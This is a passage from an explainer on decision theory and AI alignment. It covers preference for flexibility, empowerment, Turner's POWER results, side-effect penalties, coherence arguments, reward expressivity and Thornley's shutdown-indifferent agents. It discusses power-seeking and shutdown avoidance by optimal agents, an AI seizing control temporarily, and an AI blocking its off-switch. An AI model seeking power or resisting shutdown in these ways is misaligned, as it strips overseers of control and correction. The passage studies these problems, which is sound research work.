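Each s is a possible later taste, and U(b, s) is how much the agent would want option b if it had that taste. If the tastes are equally likely, this sum ranks menus in the same order as the expected utility of the best option. The agent ranks menus as if it had a list of possible tastes, though it need not have one in mind.

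But the list is not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of an agent that prefers longer menus drawn from three dishes. The agent might expect to have one favourite, worth 2, and to value the other two dishes at 1 each. Menus of one, two and three dishes then score 4, 5 and 6. Or it might expect to rank the dishes strictly, in one of three orders, with values of 2, 1 and 0. The scores are then 3, 5 and 6, which gives the same ranking of menus.

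Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menu. For example, a menu might contain dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3, to which we add a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2. If the agent expects to have one favourite and no other preferences, the menu's score stays at 5. If it expects a strict ranking, the addition raises the score from 4.5 to 5. Dekel and colleagues proved that choices between such menus determine the set of possible later tastes, provided that each follows expected utility theory.

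The probabilities of the tastes are still undetermined, because a taste with probability 0.5 and utilities of 10 and 2 contributes as much to the sum as one with probability 0.25 and utilities of 20 and 4. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, addresses this by letting choices between menus depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, combine choices between menus with what the agent later picks from them. If the agent correctly anticipates those picks, their frequencies determine whether a taste has probability 0.5 or 0.25.

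Dekel and colleagues also dropped the axiom that a larger menu is never worse. An agent may prefer a smaller menu to bind itself for strategic reasons, to escape temptation as Odysseus did, or to avoid studying a long list. Their formula can include tastes that count against a menu, so adding a tempting dish can lower the menu's score. Because it allows such tastes, the formula rules out very little. In *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, Gorno (2016) showed that such a sum exists even without Kreps's two axioms about adding options. The theory therefore doesn't determine how much flexibility an agent should want, and the agent has to rely on its own beliefs about what it may come to want.

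### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, applied this idea to irreversible decisions such as developing a wild valley. Suppose a developed valley yields 4 in each of two periods. A preserved valley yields 3 in the first period and either 0 or 7 in the second, with equal probability. The planner learns which before the second period begins.

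Developing at once is worth 4 + 4 = 8. Preserving the valley for good is worth 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, and preserving it now with a fixed plan to develop it later is worth 3 + 4 = 7. A planner who compares only these plans will develop at once. But a planner who waits can develop the valley if preservation turns out to pay 0 and leave it alone if it pays 7. This is worth

3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5

so waiting is best. Arrow and Fisher called the extra 1.5 over the fixed plan a quasi-option value. It is the value of the coming information to a planner who has not yet developed the valley. After development the same information is worth nothing, because no decision remains. The 4.2 that an agent at the harbour gains by seeing the weather is the same kind of quantity.

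Quasi-option value doesn't always favour leaving things alone. If the planner would learn nothing new by waiting, waiting would be worth only 7. And if the only way to learn what the land is worth were to develop a small part of it, the value of information would be a reason to start.

### Empowerment

These calculations all need a list of possible tastes and their probabilities. Some researchers have tried to avoid needing that list by scoring a state on how much the agent can do from there. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes a maxim of the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

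Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), give an example from the board game Othello. Players improved when they discovered mobility, the number of moves available to them, as a guide to good positions. But counting moves is crude, since several moves may lead to the same result and one move may lead to different results by chance. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. An agent's empowerment over n steps is

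max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of n actions, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information S gives about A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about, so an agent with eight possible results has 3 bits. If an agent can choose which of two lamps to light, but the wrong one comes on 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits. If its choice makes no difference, it has none. The random choice in the formula is only a way of measuring influence. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that an agent seeking empowerment does not choose its actions at random in this way.

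Empowerment doesn't average over goals, so a useless option counts as much as a useful one. Klyubin and colleagues accept this. If an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it, selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

The score also depends on which results count as different. Turning a page with the left or right hand gives the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the agent also feels its hands. Klyubin and colleagues count results as different if the agent's own sensors can tell them apart. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor instead captures the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. This makes the measure more useful, but it again requires a judgement about what matters.

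### Averaging over goals

Alexander Turner's work on power keeps the goals and averages over them. A state's attainable utility for a given goal is the value it would have for an agent that pursued that goal perfectly from there. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a state's POWER as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

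V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s for reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Apart from these adjustments, this is Kreps's formula with reward functions in place of tastes.

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k endings and will stay there for good. Their utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them are below x is xᵏ, so the expected value of the best is

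∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

This is also the state's POWER. It is 1/2 with one ending, 2/3 with two and 10/11 with ten. The second ending adds 0.167, while the eleventh adds less than 0.008. Empowerment instead rises by one bit whenever the number of endings doubles, whether from one to two or from 512 to 1,024.

In the harbour example, the safe post has one ending, so its score is 1/2. The harbour lets the agent choose between two endings in either weather, so its score is 2/3. That score stays the same if the chance of good weather drops to 0.2, although the actual agent should then take the post. The score also counts sailing into a storm as an option like any other, though doing so is useless to an agent that chooses well and dangerous to one that makes mistakes.

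A state's score also depends on how the model divides up the world. Suppose the agent can stay in port with its shutters open or closed, and the model lists these as separate endings with independent utilities. The harbour's score then rises from 2/3 to 3/4, even though the actual agent values both endings at 4.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution over goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, being shut down has the most POWER. They respond by counting arrangements of the rewards instead of choosing a distribution. Suppose going left leads to shutdown and going right leads to a choice between two other endings. Three different utilities can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and in four of these the best ending is on the right. Their theorems generalise this to environments where one part contains a copy of another plus something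 more. They conclude that in such environments, for most reward functions, it is optimal to keep options open and, for agents that care about long-run average reward, to avoid being shut down.

The counting treats every arrangement equally, but Turner and colleagues point out that some are more likely than others because designers try to write good reward functions. A claim about "most reward functions" therefore describes the environment, and we can use it to predict a particular agent's behavior only if we have some reason to think that agent's goal is typical.

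The move that leads to a state with more POWER is also not always the one most likely to be best. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. North keeps three endings open and north-east only two of them, but going north takes longer to reach those two. For goals drawn at random, north-east is therefore the best move two times out of three.

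POWER assumes the agent acts optimally, which overstates what real agents can do. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows of. In their example, five endings are possible, but the agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With uniform utilities, the starting state scores 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find three of the endings, and 5/6 for one that can find all five. So an agent can gain power by learning, even if its situation stays the same.

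### Measuring another person's power

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants could try to keep that person's options open. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong if the assistant measures options by empowerment. Suppose one control panel has four buttons that achieve four things the person might want, and another has ten switches for decorative lights. The buttons provide 2 bits of empowerment and the switches provide 10, so the assistant would install the switches.

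They compare empowerment with a measure that Jobst Heitzig and a co-author, Potham, based on attaining goals. It takes the probability C(g) that the person would achieve each goal g if they pursued it, sometimes discounted for delay, and combines these as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable success. With ζ = 2, two goals the person is certain to achieve score 1, and four goals with a 50% chance each score 0. With ζ = 1, both cases would score 1. The probabilities come from a model of how the person actually behaves, so they don't depend on perfect play.

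Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the amount an observer could learn about the person's goal from watching what happens is at least this score and at most the empowerment. But an observer can learn the goal even when the person can't attain it. If someone rewired the four buttons so that each produced the wrong result, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out what the person wanted, but the person would get none of it until they learned the new layout. In random simulated environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective on its own.

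### Leaving options for later tasks

A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because nobody told it not to. Its designers know its current task but not what they will want next, so they could penalise the robot for closing off possibilities.

The simplest penalty applies whenever the robot can no longer return to its starting state. It treats breaking an egg the same as setting the kitchen on fire, so a robot that has to break eggs for an omelette has no further reason to be careful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a graded penalty instead:

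average over all states y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. R(s; y) is the reachability of y from s, the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to reach y. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

The average gives every state equal weight, so each further act of damage can add oddly little to the penalty. Suppose a room contains ten intact vases, ignoring discounting and everything else in the room. At first the robot can reach all 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase leaves 512, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has already broken several vases little reason to spare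 the rest.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a bonus for what it could still do afterwards. Each possible later task is to reach one particular state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and the bonus is proportional to the average of γᴺ over these tasks. This gives the robot a reason to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat a piece of sushi, the robot gains by taking it away, because eating it would make all later tasks involving that sushi impossible.

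Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the robot with an imaginary one that did nothing during the first task. The robot gets credit for a later task only once both would have completed it. If the robot needs three steps and the imaginary one needs five, the credit is γ⁵. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, the robot gets no credit for saving it. They prove that this removes the reason to interfere when chance plays no part, but they leave open what "doing nothing" should mean where no such action exists.

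Deciding when the comparison should begin is also hard. Suppose a robot must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, the vase breaks there, and a penalty on any difference from that world can lead the robot to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The 2018 paper avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But then a robot that has opened a door has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase, because once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline too. The 2020 paper therefore returns to a baseline that starts at the beginning. Putting the vase back and closing the door both undo something the robot did, and only the designers' wishes make the first bad and the second good.

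Turner's attainable utility preservation considers a set of other goals instead of reachable states. It penalises the average change, up or down, in how well the robot could pursue each goal, which is called its attainable utility. Suppose an action changes three attainable utilities from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.23, while a penalty on losses alone would be 0.13. Counting gains as well discourages the robot from acquiring power it doesn't need. The other goals can be random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), preserving attainable utility for a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. This is encouraging, but it must depend on the environment, since a random goal protects a vase only if breaking the vase changes how well the robot could pursue that goal.

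### When to stop keeping options open

Flexibility is valuable only while the agent still has something to learn. Suppose keeping both A and B available reduces the agent's reward by 1 a day. If the agent will discover its taste in two days, waiting is worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than the 7 it would get from C. If it will take four days, waiting is worth only 6, and the agent should take C now. Once it knows its taste, it gains nothing by keeping the other option available.

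An agent whose goal was to maximize a measure of its options would never choose an ending, even after it knew which one was best. With ten endings open, its POWER is 10/11, and choosing any of them would reduce it to 1/2. This endless waiting can't happen under Kreps's formula, because a menu's value comes only from the option the agent will eventually take.

Krakovna and colleagues add their bonus to the reward for the current task and give the bonus the largest weight that still allows the robot to finish it. Attainable utility preservation also needs a weight. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the original method had no principled way to choose one and no guarantee about how often things would go wrong. The 2026 method adjusts the weight while the system runs to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a target, though someone still has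 to decide which outcomes count as undesirable. The method can also use other scores in place of attainable utilities.

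## When can preferences be expressed by a utility over states at all?

Kreps's formula and Turner's POWER both assume that an agent will turn out to want an option or a state. But people also care about how they reached a state. A chess player may want to win without cheating. Someone may give a friend $20 only because of a promise made last month. In each case, two histories can lead to the same board position or the same sum in the wallet, and the person still prefers one history to the other.

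The expected-utility theorem allows a utility over states, because it works for any set of outcomes, whether they are states at one moment or whole histories. Choosing between the two is a further assumption, and it determines how much we can learn about an agent from the theorem.

### The coherence dispute

A coherence argument tries to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences ends up worse off by its own standards. In an example Yudkowsky gave in 2017, a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then pays another cent to swap back. After 100 rounds, the customer is $2 poorer and has the same pizza.

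Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, points out that this customer may not care about pizza at all. For someone who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, 200 trips for $2 is a good deal.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed that an explanation of this sort always exists if outcomes are whole histories. Take any policy, and let

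U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy for ten steps collects 10, and one that departs from it even once collects at most 9. Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. It maximises this utility perfectly, so nobody can accuse it of inconsistency. (The construction needs a small repair if the agent can affect how long it runs. A robot that skips one twitch to repair itself, and so runs for twenty steps instead of ten, would collect 19. We can prevent this by giving no further credit after the first departure.)

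The theory rules out more behavior if outcomes are states. Suppose a state records only which pizza the customer has and how much money. If swaps are free, the customer keeps returning to the same two states, and no utility can make each of them better than the other. But if each swap costs a cent, the customer never returns to the same state, and a utility that rises as the customer's money decreases would fit every swap. To call the paying customer irrational, we also have to assume that the customer would rather keep the money.

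Shah is replying to the argument that an AI much more intelligent than people would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and that such maximisers are dangerous because they pursue their goals at the expense of everything else. He answers that the twitching robot is a maximiser too, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. We would need a separate reason to think that it cares about states of the world. He adds that utilities over states leave out some of what people care about.

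*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts the argument but adds that a system will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model it as a maximiser. This fits the examples well. The description "it wants to win" is short and helps us predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. The robot's utility function just lists everything the robot does, so we could write it down only if we already knew what the robot would do.

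Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees with Shah that any behaviour could be coherent. An airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and a flight home hasn't tricked them out of their money, since they may have wanted the round trip. But she objects that Shah asks only what is logically possible, when we want to know what is likely. She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. For example, two couples might sit in parked cars, one enjoying a conversation and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

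Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function over histories makes this exact sequence ideal. But if the program has simple preferences for a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently each time, both it and its designers have a reason to change it. More consistent competitors may also do better. Grace guesses that such changes usually produce a less wasteful version of the same agent, not one that wants to twitch.

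Her reply applies only to agents that already have something like preferences about results, and some way for them or their makers to notice and fix conflicts. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people have remained inconsistent for a very long time. Her reply is a good reason to expect agents that people build or select for results to care about results. This prediction about how such agents come about is the separate support that Shah asked for.

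### Future states and other preferences

Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, typically long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. "Humans will ultimately wind up in control" is about a future state, so an AI could satisfy it by taking control now and handing it back much later. That plan would violate "Humans will remain in control."

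An agent can have preferences both about the final state and about how it gets there. Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan by how many paperclips there will be in the end and by how well the plan fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the two scores. Suppose it averages them. A plan to seize every factory might score 10 for paperclips and 0 for human control, while a plan to buy steel on the market might score 6 and 8. The averages are 5 and 7, so the AI buys steel. Byrnes admits that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. He also leaves open how an AI could learn the idea of humans remaining in control, and what it would do in strange situations where the idea no longer clearly applies.

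A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that even a utility over whole histories can't fully express what people want from an off-switch. Suppose a history scores 2 if nobody presses the switch, 1 if someone presses it and the AI turns off, and 0 if someone presses it and the AI stays on. An AI that maximised this score would let the switch work, but it would also have a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. People want an AI that would turn off if they decided to press the switch, even if they never decide to. A history contains what happened, which may not be enough to determine what would have happened otherwise.

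### From whole histories to single states

A utility over histories can give each history a number unrelated to the others. With ten states that can follow one another in any order, there are 10 billion histories of ten steps from a given start. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds three conditions, each stronger than the one before, to the usual conditions for expected utility and shows how they allow an agent to use fewer numbers.

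Chess with an opportunity to cheat shows the differences. Suppose a player can cheat in the opening, and the position afterwards is the same either way. An honest win is worth 10 and an honest loss 0. Four players feel differently about cheating:

| How cheating matters | Cheated win | Cheated loss | Strongest condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 0 | Path-obliviousness |
| It costs 4 | 6 | −4 | Additivity |
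| It halves whatever follows | 5 | 0 | Memorylessness |
| It makes winning shameful | −5 | 0 | Expected utility only |

*Memorylessness* requires the agent to rank the possible futures from a state in the same way whatever came before. The player in the last row breaks it, because after cheating this player would rather lose. So does the person with the $20, who wants to hand it over after a promise and keep it otherwise. If the condition holds, there is a reward r and a positive multiplier m for each step, and a history that starts with step t and continues with τ has utility

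u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

The result follows because the agent ranks futures after step t just as it ranks them on their own, and two utilities that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The change of zero is r(t), and the change of unit is m(t). With ten states and no separate actions, there are 100 possible steps, each with its own r and m, so 200 numbers replace the 10 billion.

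Memorylessness also lets each state have a single value. The past multiplies the utility of every future by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each, so it never changes which future is best. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some best policy then depends only on the current state, provided that the utilities of endless histories converge. For the player in the last row, the position after the opening has no single value. When a sure win is available, the position offers 10 more if the player has been honest, but a player who has cheated can do no better than lose.

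A memoryless agent can prefer one trip to another even when it finds each half of the preferred trip worse. Suppose going by the coast is worth 1 and going inland 0, and a stay in a palace is worth 10 and one in a hut 5. If the coast road leaves the traveller so tired that m, the multiplier on the value of the stay, is 0.1, then the coast and the palace are worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If the inland road leaves m at 1, going inland to the hut is worth 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, so the agent prefers that trip.

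*Additivity* rules this out. It requires the strength of a preference between two futures, as measured by gambles, to be the same whatever came before. The player for whom cheating halves everything breaks this condition, since winning instead of losing is worth 10 to that player after an honest opening and only 5 after a dishonest one. Under additivity, every multiplier is 1, and the formula becomes

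u(t, then τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

Two coin tosses show why. The first gives either step t followed by τ, or nothing, and the second gives either step t alone or τ alone. Additivity makes the agent indifferent between them, so r + m × u(τ) must equal r + u(τ), and m must be 1 unless τ is worth nothing. With m = 1, utility is the undiscounted sum of rewards from the first section. It needs one number per step, 100 in all, and the agent can plan each part of a history separately.

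*Path-obliviousness* requires that only the start and end of a history matter. A history from state s to state s′ then has utility

u = φ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is a "potential", which gives each state one number. Ten numbers are now enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as cases where only the result counts, and gymnastics, diving and figure skating as cases where the performance itself matters. The player who puts a fixed cost of 4 on cheating breaks the condition, because an honest and a dishonest win end in the same position.

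This last theorem gives the clearest answer to when a utility over states is enough. It also has a striking consequence, which is that any round trip is worth exactly φ(s) − φ(s) = 0. Someone who flies to Paris for a week and comes home has gained nothing unless the final state differs from the first, for example because it includes the memories. (Adding a difference of potentials to other rewards can leave an agent's behaviour unchanged, which becomes a problem when we try to work out its goals from its values.)

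### Discounts that vary

Discounting multiplies future rewards by a factor below 1, so a discounted sum of rewards is memoryless but not additive. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can get the same effect without a multiplier by supposing that the process has some chance of ending at each step. A 10% chance is like a discount factor of 0.9.

Stationarity, a condition Koopmans proposed in 1960, explains why the factor is usually constant. If two futures begin the same way, replacing their shared beginning shouldn't change which is better. For an agent that values a stream of payments by a weighted sum, this means each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. The person in Strotz's example violates stationarity by preferring 6 today to 10 in two days, but preferring the 10 if ten identical days are added to the front of both.

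Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a constant discount factor can't express every reasonable preference. He added conditions to those of expected utility and derived a discount that depends on the state and the action. Such a discount is needed to describe the player for whom cheating halves the value of whatever follows. With a constant factor, the difference in value between winning and losing would be the same after cheating as after playing honestly.

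Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) test this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, using a discount that can vary from step to step. They look for the exact conditions under which a goal can be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

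They first show how to compare the sizes of two preferences using only an agent's choices between gambles. If A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D, the agent should be indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. Gambles with unequal odds can compare preferences of different sizes. Their condition, temporal γ-indifference, uses such gambles to require that putting step t in front of two histories multiplies the size of the preference between them by γ(t). When γ = 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories an extra step will delay.

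For example, suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and step t has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. With t in front, A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and B is worth 3, so the difference has fallen from 6 to 3. Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies their condition and the usual ones exactly when

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), with γ(t) between 0 and 1

The preferences determine γ. If γ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts in the usual way, and if it is sometimes 0, the problem divides into separate episodes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier can be larger than 1 but never 0, so neither result fully contains the other. For endless problems, Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if the first is ahead from some step onwards. This is only one of several possible rules.

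The choice of discount factor matters to someone who would rather have a life that improves than one that declines. If an improving life scores 1, 2 and 3 over three years and a declining one scores 3, 2 and 1, both add up to 6 without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improving life totals 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23 and the declining one 5.61, so ordinary discounting ranks the declining life higher. A multiplier of 1.1 ranks the improving life higher, by 6.83 to 6.41, but only by making later years count for more.

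A reward that depends on the step from one year to the next can also take account of the change itself. Adding half of every rise and subtracting half of every fall gives the improving life 7 and the declining one 5. These adjustments add up to half the difference between the last year and the first, whatever happens in between. A reward of this kind can't express the view that only a new best year counts as progress. On that view, a rise from 1 to 2 matters in a life that began at 1 but not in one that began at 3, even though the latest step is the same in both.

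### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can describe with a reward, instead of what an agent prefers. The designer can specify a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking histories, and either ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. An example of ranking histories is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty". They prove that for each of these three kinds of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

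One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, so there are four policies, 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is the action in the first state and the second digit is the action in the second. The designer accepts every policy except 22. This would be the case if the states were morning and evening, action 1 was feeding a dog, action 2 was not feeding it, and the designer accepted any policy that fed the dog at least once.

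Suppose the rewards are x₁ or x₂ in the morning and y₁ or y₂ in the evening, with any discount already included. All three acceptable policies must be equally good:

- Policies 11 and 12 are equal, so x₁ + y₁ = x₁ + y₂, and therefore y₁ = y₂.
- Policies 11 and 21 are equal, so x₁ + y₁ = x₂ + y₁, and therefore x₁ = x₂.

But then x₂ + y₂ = x₁ + y₁, and never feeding the dog is just as good. The reward for the evening meal can't depend on whether the dog has already eaten.

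Abel and colleagues also allow a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all have higher values than the unacceptable ones. A reward of 1 per meal meets this standard, with totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. But an agent that maximises this reward will always feed the dog twice, so the reward doesn't express the designer's indifference among the acceptable policies.

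Some tasks don't meet even the looser standard. Suppose someone drives through two towns and must keep left in both or right in both. If each town has its own reward, the totals for left–left and right–right add up to the same number as the totals for left–right and right–left, so the two consistent policies can't both beat the two inconsistent ones.

A designer can always express the task of following one particular policy by giving +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out. This is close to Shah's construction and has the same weakness of not distinguishing between mistakes. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal and a fire, where walking into the fire is worse than waiting at the start, and a designer may want to tell the agent so.

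Bowling and colleagues have a related objection to defining a goal as a ranking of policies, which is that such a goal already specifies what to do and leaves the agent little to work out. They define goals as preferences over histories, before anyone has specified the environment, and leave the agent to find the behaviour that achieves them. That seems closer to what people mean by a goal, but Abel's question is still the practical one for a designer who knows which behaviours are acceptable. For each of their three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

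### Writing the past into the state

The standard reply to all these examples is that the state was incomplete. If it records whether the dog has eaten, the evening meal can earn 1 when the dog is hungry and 0 when it isn't. Feeding the dog once or twice then earns 1 in total, and never feeding it earns 0. Recording which side was used in the first town solves the driving problem, and recording outstanding promises solves the problem of the $20. Chess programs do this when they record whether the king has moved.

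However, the king's past moves affect which moves are legal later, while whether a player cheated may have no effect on the rest of the game. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. The cheated win shows that this is an assumption about what the agent wants and doesn't follow from how the world works.

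Each fact about the past added to the state makes the state space larger. Recording whether the agent has made each of ten promises multiplies the number of states by 1,024. Sometimes a short summary of the past is enough. If each year of a life has a score from 1 to 10, and a person counts only new best years, the state needs only this year's score and the best so far. That gives 55 combinations, compared with 10⁸⁰ for a full record of 80 years.

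In the limit, the state is the entire history. Every preference over histories is then a preference over states, and every utility becomes a sum of rewards, as Bowling and colleagues show by defining the reward for step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

If the opening itself is worth 0, winning earns the ashamed player +10 after an honest opening and −5 after a dishonest one. But the agent, or whoever provides the reward, has to remember everything that has happened. No state comes up twice, so the agent can't store one value per position and reuse it, or learn a state's value from repeated visits. This is one reason Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to Markov rewards.

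It also brings back Shah's problem, because when states are whole histories, a utility over states can explain any behaviour. If the state leaves out the waiter's trips to the kitchen, we can call the pizza customer inconsistent, provided we are right that the trips don't matter to the customer. If the state includes the trips, we can represent a customer who enjoys them, but the same behaviour no longer shows a mistake. Deciding how much of the past to include therefore means making a claim about what the agent cares about, and we need evidence for that claim beyond the choices we are trying to explain.

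A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that a utility over complete states could in principle express any preference over histories, because the laws of physics are reversible and a complete description of the present would therefore determine the past. No agent has a model anywhere near that detailed, so an agent has to choose what to record about the past.

### Preferences with gaps

A longer record can't help an agent that can't compare two histories. Expected utility requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers think nobody can rank. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can therefore encode only goals in which everything can be compared and has a common measure.

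For example, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2025 that developers train AI systems to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Shutdown shortens a trajectory, and he wants to prevent the systems from resisting it. Suppose an agent earns money until someone shuts it down, after either one hour or two. It prefers earning $2 in one hour to earning $1 in one hour, but it has no preference between either of these and earning $1 in two hours.

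Suppose an agent prefers $2 in one hour to $1 in one hour, but has no preference between either of these and $1 in two hours. No utility can represent these preferences. If having no preference means assigning equal utility, then both one-hour payments must have the same utility as $1 in two hours, and therefore the same utility as each other. But the agent prefers the $2. Adding a clock to the state doesn't help, because a utility would still make every pair of trajectories comparable, including the pairs this agent can't compare.

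Thornley argues that such an agent would not pay to avoid being shut down. Suppose it will have $5 if the shutdown comes early and $9 if it comes late, and for $1 it can make an early shutdown less likely. Paying leaves it with $4 or $8, so it is worse off whenever the shutdown comes, and it has no preference between early and late shutdown that could make up for the loss. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay to protect itself against an accident that would end its run early, and its designers might regret that. Thornley proves that under some further conditions the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the chances of each length of run. Whether training can reliably produce such an agent is a separate question.

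An agent with such gaps could end up worse off by trading. It could swap $2 in one hour for $1 in two hours, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for $1 in one hour. Coherence arguments rely on losses like this, but *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid risking them. This agent, for example, can refuse the second swap if it follows a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already given up. Another agent that began with $1 in two hours may accept the same offer under that rule. The two can therefore choose differently from the same state because they have given up different things.

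## What value does a state have if the future never ends?

Thornley's agents all shut down eventually, but many models have no final step. Weitzman (1973) notes in *Duality Theory for Infinite Horizon Convex Models* that planners may leave out a final date because any date, and any conditions set for it, could seem arbitrary. Backward recursion then has no endings to start from, and the rewards may not have a meaningful total. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

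### Four ways to compare endless rewards

*Discounting* makes the total finite. If no reward is above 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an endless history is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the weight of a single step falls below 1% after 459 steps. But the agent may then turn down lasting gains. Suppose it can give up a reward of 100 now to receive 1 at every later step. It refuses because the discounted later rewards are worth only 99, although without discounting they would make up the loss after 100 steps and then keep growing forever.

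The *long-run average* is the limit, as n grows, of the total over the first n steps divided by n. An agent that maximises it accepts this offer, because an average of 1 is higher than an average of 0. But such an agent ignores anything that happens only a finite number of times, so it is indifferent to losing a million once.

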